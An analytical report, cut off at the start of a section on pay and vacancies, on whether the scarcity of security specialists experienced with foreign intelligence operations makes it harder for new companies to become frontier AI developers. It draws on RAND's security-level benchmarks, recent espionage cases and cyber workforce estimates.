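# The shortage of security specialists able to defend AI companies against foreign intelligence services, and whether it keeps new frontier developers out

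## Why a new AI developer may need people who have faced foreign intelligence services

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. These models are valuable to other companies and to governments, and some governments run intelligence services and hacking groups with far more people and patience than the criminals a company usually faces. Defending against these state attackers calls for state-level specialists, people with hands-on experience of carrying out or defending against operations by capable states. Such specialists appear to be scarce, and large AI companies and governments already compete for them. An entrant, meaning a company trying to become a frontier developer, has to join that competition, and where a job needs a US government security clearance, the wait can last months. Whether the shortage keeps entrants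 out or only makes entry more expensive depends on what they have to protect, who is likely to attack them, and what one means by a barrier to entry.

### What a state would want to steal

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a fragment of a word. Newer models have long surpassed both, but the gap between training and running costs explains the appeal of theft, because a thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND considered this harder to keep secret than the weights and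 perhaps possible to infer from them. The developer cannot monitor or restrict what anyone does with the stolen copy.

States have motives besides saving money. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the most valuable models to be those that can automate AI research, and argue that rival states will want to acquire these models or stop others from having them. The document is the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. It covers models, as well as research and software that would help a rival build something comparable. It also covers the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation.

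Research knowledge is harder to guard than weights, because a weight file can run to terabytes while a researcher can give away a good method in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen method is useful only to a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but a large state may well have all of these. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about human intelligence: bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, and employees who talk too much. Researchers, executives and anyone else with access or knowledge are therefore targets.

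### The opponent in numbers

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
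| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

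An OC4 operation has ten times the headcount and budget of an OC3 operation. More importantly, it can draw on legal cover, intercepted communications, and professionals who recruit informants or enter buildings. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year, so an AI company could face one without being any government's top priority. OC5 operations are much rarer, with only a handful under way at a time.

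The budgets look small for the operations they fund. Ten million dollars among 100 people is $100,000 each, which would barely cover a year's wages. States can operate on that budget because they reuse tools they already have. One of their most useful tools is the zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not know about and so has not fixed. A state that has found one can use it in several operations. A defender who assumes that the attacker develops everything from scratch will therefore overestimate how much the attacker has to spend.

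Thiergart and colleagues describe the same top opponent, with about 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to work. They took this description from RAND's framework, so it isn't an independent estimate. RAND based its classes on interviews with about 30 experts and a review of published cases. The experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about weaker ones, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

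To each class of attacker RAND matches a Security Level for the system that holds the weights:

- SL1 is a system that can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state attackers.
- SL5 is a system for which one could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

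The wording is weaker for the top level, SL5, because RAND considered it unattainable in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it an option by 2028 or 2029. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, likewise concludes that no existing facility or plan can defend frontier AI against such operations while leaving it fully usable. Its writers include creators of the RAND framework. Today's frontier developers have not reached SL5 either.

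### The public evidence that spies target AI companies

Two criminal cases from late 2026 bear on the question. In October, US prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI over a recorder in a conference room, which was behind a television, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). He is charged with intercepting oral communications, not espionage, and the complaint contains no account of what he wanted the recordings for. Prosecutors alleged links to the Saudi state later, when they argued against bail. They alleged that he had been in contact with the royal family and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to fly home (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). A judge agreed that he was a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders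 Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026), but by late November he was free on bond. His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to Combs (*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

The other case concerns a defence software company. In November prosecutors charged a Russian man with acting as an agent of Moscow and with stalking. The indictment does not name the company, but Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, understood it to be Palantir. The man allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés, carried Wi-Fi equipment his handlers could operate remotely, and posed as a food courier to check who lived at employees' addresses. He received three payments of $15,000 for this. Court filings do not establish whether he obtained any data. He told investigators that the company was targeted because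 it was helping Ukraine, so the case is weak evidence that Moscow wants AI models, but better evidence that a state can send someone to employees' homes for little money.

Company statements add a little evidence. OpenAI said it had no indications that its engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock-market listing, said people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such filings, and the sentence the article quotes does not link the applicants to a state. The chip maker Nvidia opened an investigation into allegations that foreign intelligence had targeted its chief executive, but its board said it had no reason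 to believe that company secrets were compromised, according to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang amid allegations he was target*.

The Nvidia allegations rest on press reports of a suspicion, which are weaker evidence than a charge, let alone a conviction. MacDonald (2026), in *NVIDIA is investigating reports that CEO Jensen Huang was the target*, noted that the New York Times and the Financial Times had linked the chief executive to a woman suspected of being a spy. The Financial Times has also reported, in an article that Constantin summarised, that state espionage now targets the biggest technology companies and that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence.

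The US National Security Agency is working with AI companies on their defence and says foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency was responding to reports that it had slowed AI research down, and it named no cases.

None of this establishes that a state has taken a frontier developer's weights. The cases involve people and buildings, and the courts have yet to decide them. The absence of publicly known network break-ins is hard to interpret, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. A new developer planning its defences has good reason to expect attempts on its staff and offices, but much less evidence for judging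 the risk of a full OC4 or OC5 operation.

### What ordinary corporate experience leaves out

Most corporate security teams spend their time defending against criminals. They patch known flaws, enforce strong log-ins, train staff to recognise fraudulent emails and respond to alerts. Suppose a team like this guards a new developer's model weights, and a foreign intelligence service persuades a qualified engineer to apply for a job there. The engineer passes the background check because the degree and clean record are genuine. Once hired, the engineer swaps a colleague's USB cable for one that looks identical. RAND found a cable on sale for $180 that can give full remote control of a device. From the colleague's computer, the service's hackers reach the server that holds the weights by using a zero-day, a flaw for which no patch exists. Software that looks for known attacks has nothing to match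 it against. The hackers then copy the weights in small pieces that resemble normal work.

The team in this example has made no mistake by the standards of its trade. Someone who had run or fought such operations would have assumed from the start that the attacker already has a person inside and a zero-day, a flaw that nobody else knows about. That assumption leads to different defences. RAND's benchmark for SL4, for example, includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to copy, which gives the defenders time to notice. The benchmark also requires a ban on devices near the machines, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and four independent layers of security, so that a single zero-day is not enough to reach the weights. A team that has only dealt with criminals may regard much of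 this as paranoid, and may not know how to tell whether it works. IFP points out that commercial penetration testers cannot reproduce advanced state techniques, so hiring them does not fully solve the problem.

Conventional security experience covers a large part of the job. RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights and expected most security experts to recognise the majority of them. It judged that only eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. However, even some senior experts did not know of certain state tools or presumed them infeasible. RAND concluded that reaching SL4 requires a security team with specific experience of state attackers. A new developer would therefore need many conventional security engineers and some specialists in state attacks.

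Experts disagree about whether the specialists would make the difference. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker. If so, an entrant needs far fewer specialists, although the SL3 benchmark already calls for some experience of advanced persistent threats (APTs), the skilled and well-funded groups that pursue one target over a long time, often for a state. Others maintained that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case no amount of hiring will protect the weights from a state determined enough to steal them. The case for competing hard for these people depends on both groups being wrong, and the published evidence does not settle whether they are.

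### What would count as a barrier to entry

Broadly, a barrier to entry is anything that makes it costlier or slower for a newcomer to enter a market than it is or was for the firms already there. Economists have used narrower definitions, and two of the best known conflict. In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), Joe Bain defined a barrier as an advantage of established sellers over potential entrants, which he measured by how far they could keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In *The Organization of Industry* (1968), George Stigler counted only production costs that newcomers must bear but existing firms do not.

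Bain and Stigler disagree about whether a cost that every company pays can be a barrier to entry. Suppose a team able to face state attackers costs every frontier developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. An incumbent with $10 billion in sales spends half a per cent of its revenue on the team, and an entrant with $500 million spends ten per cent. Bain would see a barrier if this burden let the incumbent charge high prices without attracting competitors. Stigler would not, because both companies pay the same amount. He would see one only if the entrant had to pay more than the incumbent for the same protection, for instance because specialists demand a premium to join an unproven company.

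Stigler's test is harder to apply because incumbents and entrants have to pay for security specialists at different stages. A company that reached the frontier before states took much interest could postpone the expense until it had revenue, but an entrant whose first strong model attracts state attackers cannot. Incumbents pay for specialists now but did not have to pay for them to enter, so the result depends on whether the test compares present costs or entry costs. At SL5 the entrant's disadvantage looks smaller, since no incumbent has built a system that meets that level and every company would still have most of the work ahead of it.

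"Shortage" is also ambiguous. It can mean that few people anywhere can do the work. That raises pay for all employers, but an entrant with enough money can still outbid the others, so a small pool of specialists would not by itself be a barrier in Stigler's sense, though it could be in Bain's. "Shortage" can also mean that the supply grows slowly, because experience of state operations takes years to acquire. Higher pay then moves existing specialists between employers long before it produces new ones, and the last company to start waits longest. Separately, an incumbent may be able to hire people whom an entrant could not get at the same salary, perhaps because it employs their former colleagues or holds the government contracts that let them keep their clearances. This would be a barrier under either definition if the entrant had to pay extra to make up for it.

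Each problem should affect the labour market differently. A small pool of specialists would raise pay at both incumbents and entrants. A slow supply would leave posts empty for months even after pay had risen. If access were unequal, specialists would turn down an entrant's better offer to work for an incumbent or a government.

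## Working out what security team is needed

Before recruiting, a new developer has to decide how many security staff it needs and how many of them must be state-level specialists. RAND's 2024 report gives figures for both in the detailed benchmarks for its five Security Levels (SLs). The figures rise steeply between SL3 and SL4, an increase that is much harder for a small company to meet than for a large one.

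### RAND's staffing benchmarks

At SL1, the security team may be one person who can handle a rudimentary breach. SL2 calls for a qualified team, in-house or external, on call at all hours. RAND first specifies a team size at SL3, asking for two dozen people or 5 per cent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. At least one of them must have hands-on experience of APT operations at the level of a capable state, in either attack or defence. The team should also have experience from several leading organisations.

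SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people or more. At least ten need hands-on experience of state operations, and the team must include a significant number of top experts who can find zero-days of worldwide importance. The team also needs what RAND calls "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises on security, whether developers, users or the company's own leaders ask for them.

The benchmark gives no new headcount for SL5, but it adds a dedicated team that searches for zero-days and other flaws in the systems around the weights. The team is modeled on Google's Project Zero, a corporate group that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software.

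The SL4 line specifies ten people with "independent" experience, "including both offensive and defensive". This could mean that some of the ten have offensive experience and others defensive, or that each has both. The first reading seems more natural, because the SL3 line accepts either kind, and the second would leave far fewer candidates. "Independent" presumably means that ten veterans of the same operation would not meet the requirement.

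### An entrant of 200 and an incumbent of 5,000

This example compares an incumbent that employs 5,000 people with a 200-person entrant that wants to reach SL4 within 24 months. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 must still meet the 5 per cent rule from SL3.

| Minimum | Entrant, 200 staff | Incumbent, 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Security team at SL3 | 24 (12% of staff) | 250 (5%) |
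| Security team at SL4 | 100 (50% of present staff) | 250 (5%) |
| State-level specialists at SL3 | 1 | 1 |
| State-level specialists at SL4 | 10 | 10 |

At SL3 the two rules give the same team size at 480 employees, where 5 per cent of staff is 24 people. A smaller company needs more than 5 per cent of its staff in security. At SL4 the two rules give the same team size at 2,000 employees.

An incumbent that meets SL3 already has a large enough security team for SL4. It still needs as many as nine state-level specialists and some people who can find zero-days, but it can hire them as other staff leave. The entrant has to find the same rare people and also expand its team from 24 to 100. If it hires all 100 on top of its present workforce, a third of the company will work in security. If it started with no security team, it would have to hire about four people a month for two years, and the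 last of them would arrive at the deadline, too late to build anything.

The number of state-level specialists a developer needs does not depend on its size. This makes some sense, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a model will not send a smaller team just because the developer has fewer employees. The entrant therefore needs the same minimum number of these specialists, who are the scarcest, as a company 25 times its size.

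At least a few of the ten specialists have to be among the entrant's first hires. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before paying for the next, but it advises organisations that must climb several levels within a few years to start early on whatever takes longest. For the entrant, that includes storage for the model weights. SL4 calls for physically separate storage with hardware limits on outgoing data, which RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide. Someone who understands state attackers should therefore review the storage design before the company signs a contract for a data centre.

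### Which jobs need state experience

RAND does not divide the 100 people into roles, but most of the roles can be inferred from its SL4 controls. How much government experience each role needs is a matter of judgement.

| Role | Typical work at SL4 | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Manage accounts, access rights, software updates and networks | Good general engineers |
| Detection and response | Monitor all traffic to and from the weights; answer alarms at any hour | General engineers, led by people who have tracked or run state operations |
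| Internal testing | Try to smuggle the weights out, starting from the server that holds them | Mostly people with state experience |
| Vulnerability research | Find zero-days in software the company relies on | Rare experts, though not necessarily from governments |
| Hardware | Build slow, single-purpose connections to the weights; audit the code inside chips and network cards | Chip and firmware engineers, with state expertise on eavesdropping |
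| Physical security | Guard entrances; search for hidden devices | Ordinary guards, under someone who knows how spies enter buildings |
| Counterintelligence | Recognise and investigate attempts to recruit staff | People with state experience |
| Insider risk | Screen employees; follow up reports of odd behaviour | Investigators, lawyers and personnel staff, with counterintelligence advice |

Many roles need a mixture of general engineers and people with experience of state hackers, and detection is an example. At SL4 the team must be able to match every communication in its monitoring logs to a small set of well-understood behaviours, and anything else raises an alert. General engineers can build and run this system. But most alerts will be harmless, and somebody has to decide which ones deserve a week of investigation. A person who has seen how state hackers disguise their work is likely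 to choose better.

Much of a security team's headcount goes to round-the-clock coverage. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Two desks take about ten. Few of these people need a background in intelligence, provided they can reach someone who has one.

Vulnerability researchers are rare, but not all of them work for governments. Google, for example, employs a team of them called Project Zero. Candidates can also prove their skill by pointing to flaws they have already found. A new developer can therefore look for these researchers in a wider market than it can for counterintelligence officers.

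Insider-risk work depends heavily on colleagues reporting their concerns. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. An ordinary investigator can run a reporting line and follow up on reports, but would want help from counterintelligence with the harder task of telling an unhappy employee from one whom a foreign service has recruited.

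The SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. Supply chains also belong on the entrant's list, because RAND wants the company to monitor and secure everything it buys, including the air conditioners, even at SL3. Engineers and purchasing staff can do most of this work.

Ten state-level specialists are not many for these jobs. Assigning two each to detection, internal testing, physical security, counterintelligence and insider risk would leave nobody for hardware, and a field would have only one specialist whenever the other was away.

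### How far to trust the figures

The benchmarks rest on expert judgement. RAND reports 32 interviews when describing its methods and 31 in its conclusion. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, six were government specialists in information security, and two were experts on insider threats. The published list of opening questions covers routes of attack and security measures, but not the size of a team. The experts did comment on later drafts of the benchmarks, which RAND revised over several rounds without a fixed formula. The figure of 100 is therefore a round number that remained after well-informed people had commented. Nobody derived it from the workload or from a comparison of companies that had and had not lost their weights.

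The SL3 figures have firmer support than those for SL4. Experts who disagreed about SL3 mostly wanted it slightly stricter or looser, but they disagreed about fundamentals above that level. If those who considered the SL3 measures sufficient are right, the entrant needs 24 people and one state-level specialist, instead of 100 people and ten of these specialists, who are the scarcest.

Experts also disagreed on two narrower questions that affect staffing. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The other dispute was over limits on how fast data can leave the system, which supporters considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and opponents considered ineffective and very harmful to it. A company that can rely on both limits has less to monitor and could probably manage with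 fewer people in detection and insider risk.

The best argument that a team of 100 is too large for a small company is that the entrant has fewer laptops, offices and employees to protect than the incumbent, and may be able to restrict access to the weights to 15 people. But some of the work hardly shrinks with the company. Whether it has 200 employees or 5,000, someone must answer alarms at night and the team must maintain four independent layers of defence.

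Choosing posts to cut would be risky for the entrant. According to RAND, the experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which contribute most to security, so a company cannot tell which 30 of its 100 posts it could do without. The mix of skills seems a safer guide to the team needed than the total number of posts. The evidence does not show whether the entrant needs seven, ten or fifteen state-level specialists, but given the list of roles, one or two seem unlikely to be enough.

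### What SL5 and secret research would add

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets no team size, but several of its rules increase the number of staff needed. Everything connected to the protected network must be inside "Red Zones", physically hardened rooms or buildings. Only people in the highest of five internal vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. For one zone in use around the clock, this means 336 hours of attendance a week, or more than eight people on 40-hour weeks and about ten once holidays are covered. A second site would need another ten. Top-tier staff must also escort everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, and one of them must take part whenever an operation on the weights requires two approvals.

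The escort rule also applies outside the security team. A researcher who uses the protected network has to sit in a Red Zone, and so needs either the highest tier of vetting or an escort. In a company of 200, where much of the staff does research, this could affect a large part of the workforce.

Other rules create work for reviewers and hardware engineers. The company must hold outside data in a separate area while software screens it for attempts to poison or manipulate the model. People then review what the software has flagged, or a large enough sample to check that the software works. Code has to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run beside the weights. The company must test a sample of its AI chips on delivery and inspect critical parts, for instance by X-ray. It also has to agree security features with chip makers during chip design, so it must employ people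 who can do this years before the hardware arrives.

This calls mostly for trustworthy custodians, careful reviewers and good hardware engineers, and less for veterans of state hacking. SL5 might therefore increase demand for thoroughly vetted staff more than for state-level specialists. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. That leaves little time for recruitment, so a company that wants the option would have to employ much of the team before it knows whether it will need it. These requirements may change, because Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise their draft significantly.

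Protecting research ideas adds more tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's five levels from weights to ideas, also give no team size. Their main method is to divide research into compartments so that no single employee can give away everything. At their fourth level, each compartment needs its own independent security assessment. Employees with powerful access rights must take holidays and rotate duties so that a stand-in has a chance to notice anything wrong. At least two people must therefore be able to do each of these jobs. Other staff review foreign travel, personal relationships and publications, look for suspicious patterns in building entries and communications, and monitor radio signals for hidden transmitters. At the fifth level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would be especially difficult for a small company, which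 often depends on one expert to help several teams.

The entrant can protect its ideas less strongly than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses the fourth level for weights and the second for ideas. The second level consists largely of good habits, such as sharing sensitive results only with those who need them and promptly withdrawing access when people leave. Choosing it for ideas would spare the entrant many security hires, but this level does not aim to stop insiders or foreign intelligence services. The choice makes sense if the company's main asset is a trained model, but much less sense if its advantage is a method that a researcher could explain in conversation.

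The 20 experts who took part also disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The entrant's plan may therefore depend on whom it hires first, because a security chief from a software company and one from an intelligence agency could draw up quite different lists of posts.

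### Two ways to hire the wrong team

Suppose the entrant fills its 100 posts quickly with engineers from banks and cloud companies. They would do a lot of good by reducing basic weaknesses such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and gullible employees. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit these weaknesses, and a state would use them too. But the engineers would write their alarms from published reports of past attacks and test them against the same reports, so passing the tests wouldn't show that the alarms could detect a new kind of attack. Nobody on the team would be responsible for the risk that a foreign intelligence service recruits a technician at the firm that maintains the cooling equipment.

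Thirty more engineers would not help because, as RAND points out, extra spending on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defence against another. They could even weaken security, since each engineer with administrator rights is one more person a foreign service could bribe or threaten.

Suppose the entrant instead hires the retired head of a government hacking unit. This hire may only appear to meet the SL3 requirement for one person with state experience, because the experience must be hands-on and a senior official may have spent the last ten years managing other people's operations. Someone who knows how to break into networks may also know little about recruiting informants or tampering with chips, and no colleague will be qualified to notice the resulting mistakes. If the new chief resigns, the company will again have no state-level specialist.

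Hiring a well-known security chief does not give the security team authority either. Six weeks before a product launch, for example, the chief might discover an unrecorded copy of the weights on a research server and ask for a delay to find out who has used it. The head of product could refuse, and the launch would go ahead. In a company that met the SL4 benchmark, the security team could veto such decisions in practice as well as on paper.

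The entrant would do better to start with three or four state-level specialists from different fields, give them that veto, and let them decide what the general engineers should build. The drawback is that it would first have to hire the people who are hardest to find.

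## Estimating how many qualified people there are

No government or company publishes a count of state-level specialists. Even ordinary cyber staff are hard to count. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that most federal agencies lacked good data on the size of their own cyber workforce. An entrant that needs ten specialists therefore has to estimate how many exist by looking at the places where people gain the experience. The estimate will be rough, but it can help the entrant judge whether it will be harder to find these ten people or to fill the other 90 posts on the security team.

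### Where people gain the experience

Governments provide most of it. Signals-intelligence agencies intercept communications and break into foreign computers, and the largest is the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its size is secret, but Defense One (2025) cites a fact sheet from the state of Maryland that put it at 39,000 people. Many of them will never have run a hacking operation or defended against one. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* describes civilian staff ranging from administrators to offensive hackers. The planned cut of 1,500 to 2,000 posts was 8 per cent of the civilian staff, which implies a total of 19,000 to 25,000 civilians.

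Military cyber commands are the other large source. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) lists 434 US military organisations with 60,763 staff and 9,501 contractors. These totals include everyone assigned to the organisations, whatever their job, and much of the work is running and maintaining networks. Organisations aligned with US Cyber Command, which directs the military's operations in cyberspace, have 14,542 staff and 6,285 contractors. The teams that carry out the command's main missions had 6,200 people when they first reached full strength, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command's Mission Forces Reach Full Operational Capability*. The Cyber National Mission Force, one part of Cyber Command, has about 2,000 people in 39 teams, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

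The mission teams thus contain less than a tenth of the people in all military cyber organisations, and even their 6,200 members presumably include planners and support staff. Adding the NSA's headcount to the military's would count some people twice, because military personnel also serve at the agency.

Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, and Israel's Unit 8200 do similar work. Many of Unit 8200's conscripts leave for private companies in their twenties, so Israel probably supplies more candidates than its size would suggest.

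People can also gain the experience in private companies. Large technology companies employ researchers who look for zero-days and teams that track state hackers across their products. Incident-response firms such as Mandiant remove intruders from clients' networks. Companies rarely publish how many people do this work, and some of those people are former government staff who would already be counted in an estimate of people who have left government. Those who learned the work in a company have probably seen little espionage other than hacking.

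### Why the headline figures do not measure this pool

The best-known number in the field is the "workforce gap" published by ISC2, a professional association that certifies security staff. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the gap at 4.8 million people worldwide, against an active workforce of 5.5 million. ISC2 calculated the gap by subtracting the number of staff already working from the number that survey participants said their organisations needed. The gap therefore includes staff whom organisations want but have no money to hire. Closing it would mean almost doubling the world's security workforce, and few employers have shown that they want to pay for that.

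The 4.8 million figure is also the latest. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) does not estimate the gap, because participants had come to consider skills shortages more important than a lack of staff. Neither edition distinguishes people who have faced state attackers from those who protect a shop's payment system.

CyberSeek, a US website on the security labour market, compares the number of workers with the number of job advertisements. In June 2025 it reported 74 available workers for every 100 advertised jobs (CyberSeek, 2025). Its earlier *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map*, which used data from 2023 and early 2024, showed 83. This ratio is closer to real demand than ISC2's gap because it counts jobs that employers have advertised. However, CyberSeek sorts the advertisements into broad, overlapping categories, the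 largest of which in 2025 was oversight and governance, with 355,590 of them. An advertisement for someone who has tracked Russian military hackers would be counted under "protection and defense", with nothing to distinguish it from the others there.

Counts of security clearances are a poor measure of how many people are qualified, because most people who hold a clearance could not defend a data centre. A clearance is evidence that the government trusts someone with secrets, and people who have worked on state operations have usually held one. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees government vetting, charts everyone eligible for national security work at the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report gives no exact totals, but the chart's scale runs to seven million. The chart covers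 soldiers, civil servants and contractors, including some who have left but remain eligible. It omits the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, where many of the best candidates work.

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a much smaller estimate. It put the number of people who had significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure at about 120, the equivalent of 40 to 60 people working full-time. Chaver listed the relevant organisations and guessed how many people at each were contributing. The estimate covers work relevant to existential risk, including on problems other than theft, such as verifying how others use their computers. It leaves out people who could do such work but have not yet tried, including most former government hackers. Chaver thought the field most lacked mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, national security,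 or the "hyperscalers" that run the largest cloud data centres, and people who know AI systems and hardware in depth.

### A worked estimate

A better method is to multiply the number of people who become available each year by the number of years their skills stay current. This gives the stock of qualified people outside government. Only some of them would work for an AI company, and only some of those know cloud systems or AI hardware. All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

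| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with hands-on experience who become available each year | 300 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Years before their skills date | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **People with current skills** | **900** | **4,000** | **16,000** |
| Share willing to work for an AI company | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Willing people** | **90** | **800** | **4,800** |
| Share who know cloud systems or AI hardware | 20% | 30% | 50% |
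| **Willing people who also know cloud or AI hardware** | **18** | **240** | **2,400** |

The low figure of 300 is about 5 per cent of the 6,200 people in Cyber Command's mission teams and includes nobody from elsewhere. The high figure takes 10 per cent of the 14,542 staff aligned with the command, on the generous assumption that all of them do hands-on work, and adds about 550 people from the NSA, allied governments and private companies. The NSA's cuts suggest that 300 is too low, at least for 2025. If a fifth of the 1,500 to 2,000 posts it cut belonged to people with the right experience, the NSA alone released 300 to 400 of them.

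How quickly people's skills go out of date depends on what they do next. *Hackers Wanted*, a RAND study of the cybersecurity labour market (Libicki, Senty and Pollak, 2014), warned that a few years away from the field could be crippling. But a former NSA hacker who joins an incident-response firm keeps seeing new attacks and could stay current for much longer than three years.

The share of leavers willing to work for an AI company is the hardest input to justify. Some leavers retire, some won't move to San Francisco, and others dislike AI companies or already have a better job. The share with cloud or AI skills is also uncertain. Someone who has spent ten years breaking into foreign telephone networks may never have worked in a cloud data centre, and cloud and AI skills are scarce even in the wider profession. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 41 per cent of participants named AI as a pressing need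 on their teams and 36 per cent named cloud security.

The high result is 133 times the low one. The number of people becoming available contributes most to this spread. It varies nearly sevenfold and depends on staffing figures that governments keep secret. Multiplying the shares also assumes that they are unrelated, which is probably wrong. Younger leavers, for example, may be both more willing to join AI companies and more familiar with the cloud. If 40 per cent rather than 20 per cent of the people with these technical skills were willing, the middle result would double to 480.

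*Hackers Wanted* quotes Jim Gosler, a former CIA official, who thought that about 1,000 people in the US had the specialised skills to operate effectively in cyberspace. As a rough check, we can apply the middle assumptions about willingness and technical skills to his figure, which leaves 60 people. Gosler's figure is an expert's guess from well over a decade ago, but it suggests that the low end of the range is worth taking seriously.

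Taking a fixed share of the whole workforce would be a worse method. One large government employer told Libicki and colleagues that four of its 600 cybersecurity staff, or 0.7 per cent, were in the top tier, but in an intelligence agency the share was nearer 10 per cent. Even 1 per cent of the 5.5 million workers estimated by ISC2 would be 55,000 people, and most of them presumably excel in areas other than defending against foreign intelligence services.

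### Supply against demand

If ten developers wanted to reach SL4, they would need about 100 state-level specialists and 1,000 security staff in all, at RAND's minimum. The number of willing people with the right technical background for those 100 specialist posts is 18 in the low case, 240 in the middle case and about 2,400 in the high case.

Not every specialist needs cloud expertise, since the team's general engineers can supply much of it. Without this requirement, the pool grows to 90 people in the low case, 800 in the middle case and 4,800 in the high case, and demand exceeds supply only in the low case, by a small margin. An entrant that requires every candidate to have both security and cloud backgrounds would make its search much harder. It may still need both for a few posts, such as the person who reviews the storage design for the model weights.

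In the middle case, hiring would be harder than the total of 240 people suggests. Ten developers would need to hire more than 40 per cent of them, while banks, cloud providers, defence contractors and security firms compete for the same people. "Willing" here means only that a person would consider the job. The ten specialists at each company must also cover different fields. If each developer wants one person who has dealt with state tampering in chips, and 3 per cent of the 240 have done so, there are seven candidates for ten posts. Libicki and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good cybersecurity people can move between related specialties. That is plausible for someone who moves from investigating intrusions to testing code, but less so for a hacker who takes up counterintelligence.

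Under the middle assumptions, only 48 willing people with both backgrounds become available each year, enough for four new teams of ten. Once the first developers have hired those already available, a later entrant has to wait for more to become available or persuade people to change jobs.

Frontier developers are too small a part of the market for general security staff to exhaust it. The ten developers need about 900 such staff, or one in 6,000 of the world's security workforce by ISC2's count. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from a US recruitment firm, counted 235,786 American security job advertisements in nine months. Incumbents with thousands of employees need larger teams, but even 250 people at each of the ten developers would equal about 1 per cent of those advertisements. The shortage is in the specialist tenth of the team, and is probably worst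 in the narrow fields where a company needs only one or two people.

### Pay and vacancies as a test

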